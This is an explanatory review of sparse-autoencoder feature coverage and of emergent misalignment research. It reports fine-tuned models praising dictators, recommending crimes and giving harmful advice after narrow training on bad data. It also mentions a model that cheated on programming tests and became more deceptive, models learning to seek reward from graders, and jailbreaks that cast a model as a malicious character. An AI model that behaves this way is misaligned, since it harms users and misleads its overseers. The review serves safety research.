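Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs, so it lacked concepts that the model had learned.

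The researchers then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below

1 / (number of features that are not dead)

The largest dictionary had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were live, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

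This rule may not hold exactly for other SAEs, but it gives a rough idea of what smaller dictionaries leave out. Li and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features, for which the threshold would be about one mention in 65,000 tokens. That SAE was trained on about 113 million tokens, so a concept that appeared hundreds of times in the training text would probably still have no feature of its own.

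A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. This doesn't help measure coverage, because a training set that mentions Chicago and Albany would activate both features without mentioning New York City.

The SAE's training text closely resembled Sonnet's pre-training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because it appeared too seldom in the SAE's training text or too seldom in Sonnet's.

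Experiments with artificial activations avoid this problem because the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 features whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. They trained four types of SAE, each with a dictionary of 3,200 entries. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent, so unequal frequencies seem to explain most of what it missed. Li and colleagues use an SAE of the fourth type.

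Enlarging the dictionary may help less than expected. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model how an SAE divides its features among concepts. If each concept is a single direction, the best dictionary of N features represents the N most common concepts. But a concept shaped like the ring of months can absorb many features, each of which slightly improves the reconstruction. Let α describe how quickly concepts become rarer, and β how quickly extra features reduce the error on one such concept. If β is less than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to

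N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would represent only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on rings whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping, so common concepts might take up less of a real dictionary than they did in the simulation.

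### The circularity

Developers want coverage to reveal rare concepts, but these are the least likely to have features. A poor dictionary can even produce a better score, because training data can easily cover a dictionary of only common features. If the score falls when researchers switch to a larger dictionary, it may be because the new dictionary represents rare concepts that the old one lacked.

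This problem is less serious when the SAE's training text differs from the data under study. Requests about burglary, for example, may be common enough in general conversations for an SAE to learn a feature for them, even if a small fine-tuning set contains none. Li and colleagues could identify 214 missing features only because their SAE had already learned them from other text. Coverage is therefore better at finding common concepts that a post-training set lacks than concepts that are rare everywhere. The problem is worst for pre-training data, because the SAE usually learns from similar text.

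Rare features in a dictionary may not represent rare ideas. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which change with the SAE's training seed respond mostly to infrequent surface patterns in the text. A developer who adds data for such features may add unusual wording rather than unfamiliar subjects.

### How features respond to unseen concepts

An input with an unseen concept still activates features, because the SAE has to reconstruct it with the ones it has. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied this using photographs from ten classes. They left one class, a fish called the tench, out of an SAE's training data, then looked for features that were active together on tench and not on the other classes. The table gives the F1 score for identifying tench:

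| Type of SAE | Tench in its training data | Tench left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of features | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With the sparsity penalty and no tench in training, the features picked out only 61 per cent of the tench images, but 94 per cent of the images they picked out were tench. Features learned from other classes can therefore combine to partly represent a new concept. This is a problem for coverage, because a dataset of the other nine classes could activate each of those features separately and seem complete.

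Leaving out tench hardly affected how well the SAEs represented the other classes, so one could not tell from the results for those classes that anything was missing. Tench was also the easiest class to separate in the original activations, so a less distinctive concept might be harder to recover.

Features can also take on a different meaning in unfamiliar data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy on a given dataset. One is that no feature is active only when another is, as a Labrador feature would be in a dictionary that also had a dog feature. An SAE trained on GPT-2 Small's activations for web text had no violations among pairs drawn from 3,700 features on that text or on English Wikipedia, but violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One feature that responds to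 islands and beaches in web text responded to nested indentation in code, so measuring coverage with that feature could wrongly count code as text about beaches.

Dorrell proposes these conditions as a quick test of whether a dictionary still suits the data. A failure is a useful warning, but a dictionary can pass the test and still be incomplete. Under the same theory, even the best dictionary can leave a concept in the reconstruction error if the concept varies widely while each feature is inactive.

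### Features of the model or of the data

A more basic objection is that an SAE may learn features of its own training text that the model doesn't use. The online post *Are the features learned by the model the same...* gives the example of a language model trained on text without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation format because the feature helps compress those activations, even though the model never learned to represent the format.

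The post accepts that an SAE will miss a feature of the model if the concept is absent from the SAE's training text. Its objection concerns features that exist only because a concept is common in that text. In the Wikipedia example, coverage would correctly show that the model's training data lacks the citation format, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the model already represents the format.

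Korznikov and colleagues found some support for this concern. They trained SAEs on real language models while holding either the features' directions or their activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's behaviour (0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones). Readable labels and successful edits are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own units. Normal SAEs may still find those units, but these tests are not enough to establish whether they do.

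The post suggests a stricter test, in which someone with access to the model but not the dataset tries to tell five real features from five invented ones. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead tries to train SAEs without an external dataset. Researchers could, for example, use text that the model generates. But the model would probably seldom write about concepts that were rare in its training data, so rare features would still be hard to learn.

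### Reconstruction error as an alarm

If the model represents something that no feature captures, the SAE should reconstruct the activation badly. Suresh and colleagues include reconstruction error in their energy score for this reason.

The total error can be misleading when one direction dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models up to 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs that direction perfectly but fails to explain a third of the remaining variance still explains about 99.97 per cent of the total. One real dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the total while leaving 33 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards, which reduced the error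 on the remaining variance by up to 33.9 per cent.

A large reconstruction error also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is missing. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) divide the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and learned less interpretable features, than one trained on the linear part. They suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. An alarm based on the linear part might therefore detect gaps in the dictionary better.

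Neither part reliably reveals a gap in the model. If the library's model does not represent braille and processes a braille question like any other question about books, the SAE can reconstruct the activation with little error even though the model gives the wrong answer.

### Dictionaries trained on target data

Researchers can train an SAE on text from a single subject, so that concepts rare in general text become common enough to have features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this for Gemma 2 9B, using clinical text. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error than general ones, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The general SAEs had therefore missed linear structure that a dictionary could have represented.

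Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used only 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a large collection of web text for similar passages. They then continued training a general SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. The resulting SAE had features for more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further on general web text did.

They also tried a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

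tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, while the tilted loss at t = 1 is about 3.7. As t increases, the tilted loss approaches the largest loss, 5. Training on the tilted loss favours rare concepts, but the resulting features give less precise control over individual concepts.

In another test, Muhamed and colleagues used specialised features to stop a classifier from relying on gender to distinguish professors from nurses, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12.5 per cent. This is evidence that specialised features are useful for editing a model, but the researchers did not use them to choose training data.

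A specialised dictionary can capture concepts that a general one misses, but someone has to choose the subject and supply the first examples. Library staff who had never thought of braille, for example, would not collect text about it. The specialised dictionary may also still miss concepts that are rare within the chosen subject, and it cannot find a representation that the model lacks.

### Features from another model

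A stronger model may represent concepts that a weaker one does not, so developers could use the stronger model's features to measure coverage of the weaker model's training data. Li and colleagues found that features from other models could be more useful for generating data than a model's own.

A coverage score computed with a stronger model's dictionary would describe the data as that model represents it. A missing feature would not show whether the weaker model lacks the concept or already handles it well. The stronger model's dictionary would also have gaps, and if both models learned from similar web text, many of the same concepts would be rare in both training sets.

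### Concept lists and ordinary tests

People can write a list of topics without relying on a dictionary. The library could list every service on its website, count the training questions about each, and find that none are about braille. If it had some example questions about braille, it could also train a simple classifier on the model's activations to check whether the model distinguishes them from other questions. If the classifier worked but the dictionary had no matching feature, that would suggest a gap in the dictionary.

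A linear classifier trained on the original activations can detect concepts that SAE features represent poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with photographs, the classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.998, compared with 0.897 and 0.752 for the best combinations of features from the two types of SAE. The comparison is biased towards the classifier, which had more supervision and was tested on its own training images, but the gap is large.

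Listed concepts also rarely match single features. In a separate experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for features that correspond to the first letter of a word. They examined 36 SAEs and, for each letter, took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of words beginning with that letter. Only 5 per cent of these features matched their letter closely. One feature for the letter b also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Counting the training examples of a listed concept directly is therefore safer than looking for its feature. The main weakness of a list is that it omits any concept its writers did not think to include.

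Ordinary testing can find failures whatever their cause, even in models whose activations are not public. Suresh and colleagues, for example, measured the effect of typos on GPT-4o mini. A test score alone does not show whether the data, the model's representation or something else caused a failure, and testers can miss the same subjects as people who write lists of subjects. Competency Gaps can show which subjects a test omits, but only if the dictionary has features for them.

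### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding unexpected concepts. They accept that simpler methods often work better when researchers already know what to look for. In one study they cite, classifiers using SAE features did not outperform classifiers using the original activations on 113 detection tasks. They suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

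SAEs have done better when researchers could not specify the concept in advance. In another study cited by Peng and colleagues, researchers used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes news headlines attract readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than of those generated without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A comparison of two language models showed that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, a difference few researchers would have thought to test for.

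Peng and colleagues use "unknown" for a concept that the researcher could not have named beforehand. The concept may be familiar once someone points it out, and the model may already represent it. Their argument is therefore compatible with the circularity problem. A developer who has never thought about burglary requests might discover that the training data lacks them because a feature in the dictionary does not activate on that data. But the developer cannot discover a concept this way if the dictionary has no feature for it.

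Peng and colleagues also note that once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for the concept directly and stop relying on the feature. A developer could use such labels to check whether the training data lacks burglary requests or the feature failed to respond to them.

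## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change how it behaves on subjects that the training data never mentions. Even a dictionary with a feature for every concept would not show all of these effects. If a coding dataset makes a model give dangerous medical advice, a list of the features missing from that dataset would be little help in predicting the change, because a harmless coding dataset would lack much the same features.

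### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

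As a control, Betley and others kept nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The two datasets would probably cover almost the same features, apart from a few related to teaching, but only the original dataset produced a broadly harmful model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned models on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct answers never did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing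 a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. A reward is only a number, so the model can't have copied its misalignment from another model's text.

Later studies found emergent misalignment in many other models. Turner and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

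Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same questions with harmless answers. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so that a model trained on insecure code would not count as broadly misaligned for writing malware. Misalignment in the controls was close to zero. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so the results don't show how much the effect varies between runs.

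### Doubts about the size of the effect

Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the test. Domingues and colleagues note that the rates change with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent, and a judge may mistake a confused answer for a malicious one. Two models with the same overall rate can also differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they show.

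The contrast between insecure and educational code does not always replicate. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on both datasets and found misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for educational code, reversing the original order. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data, such as answer length.

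These results make the size of the effect uncertain, but the matched controls still challenge the idea that coverage predicts how models generalise. If two datasets contain the same questions and only one makes a model broadly harmful, the subjects they cover cannot explain the difference.

### Two explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two accounts of why the harm spreads. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about the kind of person who would write them, and the model adjusts its behaviour to match that person. On the accumulation account, fine-tuning strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, some of which happen to affect other behaviour.

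A simple calculation illustrates the inference account. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that it should write as a reckless character, and a reckless character is 20 times as likely as a careful one to give a certain bad answer. Three such answers multiply the odds by 20³, to about 0.8 to 1, and a fourth raises them to 16 to 1. If the request explains that the bad code is for a security course, both characters would write it, so the odds stay the same. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how a few thousand examples on one subject could affect answers on every subject.

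Recombination can help a model handle subjects missing from its training data, and it relies on the same sharing of internal directions. If many kinds of answer depend on one direction, a good or bad change to it can affect them all.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues found evidence of such shared directions. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the pre-trained version of GPT-4o and used it to compare the finished model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average strength on the 44 test questions rose across nine misaligned models. They then steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 high-ranking features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

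The most powerful of the ten features was feature 10, labelled the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations it responds to jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to imitate many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the narrow dataset. Because the character is associated with many other kinds of behaviour, the model's answers also change on subjects outside the dataset.

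To test whether the features cause misalignment, the researchers steered with each one at the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. Adding the direction of feature 10 made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The subtraction result is more convincing because subtracting the feature reduced behaviour that the fine-tuned models already showed. Pushing a feature beyond its natural range can produce effects it does not normally have, as Che and Li found with another feature.

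Feature 10 does not account for all the harm. Strengthening it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though a feature for sarcasm could produce those errors. The fine-tuned models also differed: those trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

The source of the data also matters. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code written by people, or on people's wrong answers to mathematics problems, fewer than 1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, excluding models that had become incoherent. These datasets barely strengthened feature 10. Vulnerable code is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and much of the evidence for the effect comes from artificial data.

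### Features as an early warning

Internal features can still help predict emergent misalignment. In the main experiments, the rise in feature 10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This result may overstate how well the feature predicts misalignment, because the researchers found it using many of the same misaligned models.

A stronger result comes from datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment became measurable when 25 per cent of health answers or 75 per cent of code answers were incorrect, but feature 10 was already more active at 5 per cent. Feature 10 was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

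The researchers also measured how the features' strength changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without using the 44 questions. Feature 10 and three sarcasm features were among the 100 with the largest increases. Developers might therefore notice the change without knowing which questions would reveal it, though they would still have to work out which of the 100 features mattered.

All these measurements require the developers to fine-tune the model first. They also use the change in a feature's strength, which coverage ignores.

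### Persona vectors

In July 2025, Chen, Arditi and others introduced a way to predict such changes before training, using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. To find the vector, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and take the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. The vector need not match any feature in an SAE's dictionary.

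Let v be this direction, with its length set to one. For each training question, let a(training) be the original model's average activation on the training answer, and a(own) its average activation on the answer it would have written itself. Then

projection difference = average of (a(training) − a(own)) · v

A positive value means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers to the same questions, so fine-tuning should increase it. The library's staff could use this to check whether new training answers will make their model ruder. In this invented example, v is a direction for rudeness:

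| Training answers | Strength in training answers | Strength in the model's own answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to angry complaints | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Replies about opening hours | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Apologies for lost books | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish between the three sets, since each activates the direction. The simplest score that Kowal and colleagues used measures only the strength of activation, and would make the replies to complaints look the most dangerous. Only the difference suggests that the replies about opening hours will make the model ruder and the apologies more polite.

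Chen, Arditi and others tested their method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The shift in a model's activations along a trait's persona vector after fine-tuning correlated with how strongly the model showed that trait, at 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along other traits' vectors also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, so part of the relationship is not specific to one trait. These correlations use activations measured after fine-tuning. The projection difference needs only the original model, and it also predicted how much each dataset would strengthen a trait.

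Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the activations a question produces before fine-tuning can predict how aligned the model's answer will be afterwards. The model therefore seems more vulnerable to misalignment on some questions than on others even before fine-tuning begins.

Predicting which answers will change is easier than predicting which datasets do harm. Nadaf calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would affect a model's preference for misaligned answers to each question. The calculated effects correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes after longer training, but much of the correlation arose because answers to some questions shifted easily with any dataset. The first step on ordinary, harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

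### Removing features during fine-tuning

If a few directions cause the harm from a narrow dataset to spread to other subjects, blocking them during training should limit the spread. Casademunt and others tried this in 2025 with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They used SAEs and other tools to find directions that represented unwanted concepts, then ablated them throughout fine-tuning instead of only in the finished model. The model cannot use those directions to reduce its loss, so it has to learn the task another way. This produced about a tenth as many misaligned answers as ordinary fine-tuning, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the task the data taught.

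Nadaf ran a similar experiment with directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5 14B identical answers after two instructions, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as careful, so any difference in the activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

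Removing the shared directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that these directions can cause broad misalignment, at least in this model. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have prevented misalignment partly because the model learned little from the bad examples.

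Ordinary training can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Neither dataset had to include the questions the model had been answering harmfully. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so correct examples of the original task seem to be better at undoing the narrow behaviour.

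This repair may not always be so fast. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length.

### Examples framed as warnings

An active feature also fails to show whether training will encourage or discourage the pattern it represents. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on vulnerable code with and without labels such as "DO NOT USE", mixed with clean code. He then asked the models for programs that could plausibly contain security flaws:

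| Added training data | Answers with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Mentions of flaws in stories or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings gave essentially no protection. The percentages are consistent with 30 answers per dataset, so the two highest rates would be 25 and 23 answers. With so few answers, the warnings could have reduced the true rate by 20 points without the experiment detecting it. But the increase over the original model is much too large to be due to chance.

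Every answer from the model trained on warnings also included the warning text. The model had learned to write a warning followed by bad code, as in its training examples. This is somewhat less harmful than presenting the same code as safe, because a user might notice the warning. But a developer who hoped the examples would teach the model to avoid such code would have got the opposite result.

To explain this, Enkhbayar examined SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. One feature associated with running code activated at 150 to 180 on vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 on secure code. He infers that the model does not distinguish describing a flaw from producing one. The evidence is too weak to establish this, because text with and without the warning contained vulnerable code and would probably activate some of the same features. He also measured features and behaviour in different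 models.

Setting four related features to zero while the model answered did not help; the model still wrote vulnerable code 88 per cent of the time. Removing the same features during fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, with a modest loss of general coding ability. Enkhbayar does not report a control with random features removed, so this result alone doesn't show that those four features were responsible.

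The results are compatible with the original educational control, because Enkhbayar measured whether a model wrote the code it had seen, while Betley and others measured whether it became harmful on other subjects. Context may affect what a model infers about its character without stopping it from learning the code.

### Varied training and general strategies

If harm spreads through shared directions, bad data that covers more subjects could make it spread further. Nadaf divided a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects and found more broad misalignment than the combined effects of the separate subjects or variety alone could explain. This fits the inference account, since bad answers on several subjects are better evidence of a reckless character than bad answers on one.

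*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward instead of doing the task as intended.

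An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can use either a trick specific to each environment or a general reward-seeking strategy, and prefers whichever has the higher score. Tricks start at 0 and the general strategy at −5. Each training step adds 0.02 to the trick for the current environment and 0.01 to the general strategy everywhere. After 1,000 steps, the scores are:

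| Number of environments | Steps in each | Score of each trick | Score of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 5 |

With one environment, training favours the trick over the general strategy. With ten, each trick gets only a tenth of the practice, while every step reinforces the general strategy. *Physics of RL*, an online post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very unlikely at the start. Variety can favour useful general skills in the same way, so it is not harmful in itself.

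Evidence that reinforcement learning makes real models seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of o3 from a single training run sided more with their grader than earlier ones. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Neither study compared varied training with narrow training or measured feature coverage. The findings are a reason to test whether wider coverage strengthens unwanted strategies, but they do not show that it does.

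### The version of the claim that survives

The toxic persona is itself a feature, so a sufficiently detailed coverage report would include it. However, Li and colleagues' score would either exclude the feature as irrelevant to programming or count its activation as filling a gap in coverage. In the latter case, the feature that makes the model harmful would raise the dataset's score.

Emergent misalignment shows that models can fail even when the features involved are not rare, since requests for ways to make money are common. This is compatible with the claim that models fail more often on rare features, but it means a developer cannot assume that fine-tuning will leave behaviour unchanged in areas the new data does not cover. The Qwen Team's targeted safety data likewise changed how readily the model complied with requests in general.

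The claim that higher coverage produces better models was already limited to datasets of similar size, style and accuracy. It can hold only if the answers in those datasets also appear to have similar intent. The repair claim needs a similar limit. Examples of a missing subject may give a model knowledge or practice it lacks, as braille answers could for the library's model. But if a model knows the right answer and has started to behave like a reckless character, correct examples on a different subject may be enough to repair it.

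Internal-feature coverage can suggest which subjects and skills a dataset gives a model no chance to practise. Predicting how the model will behave also requires comparing the training answers with the answers it would have given before fine-tuning.
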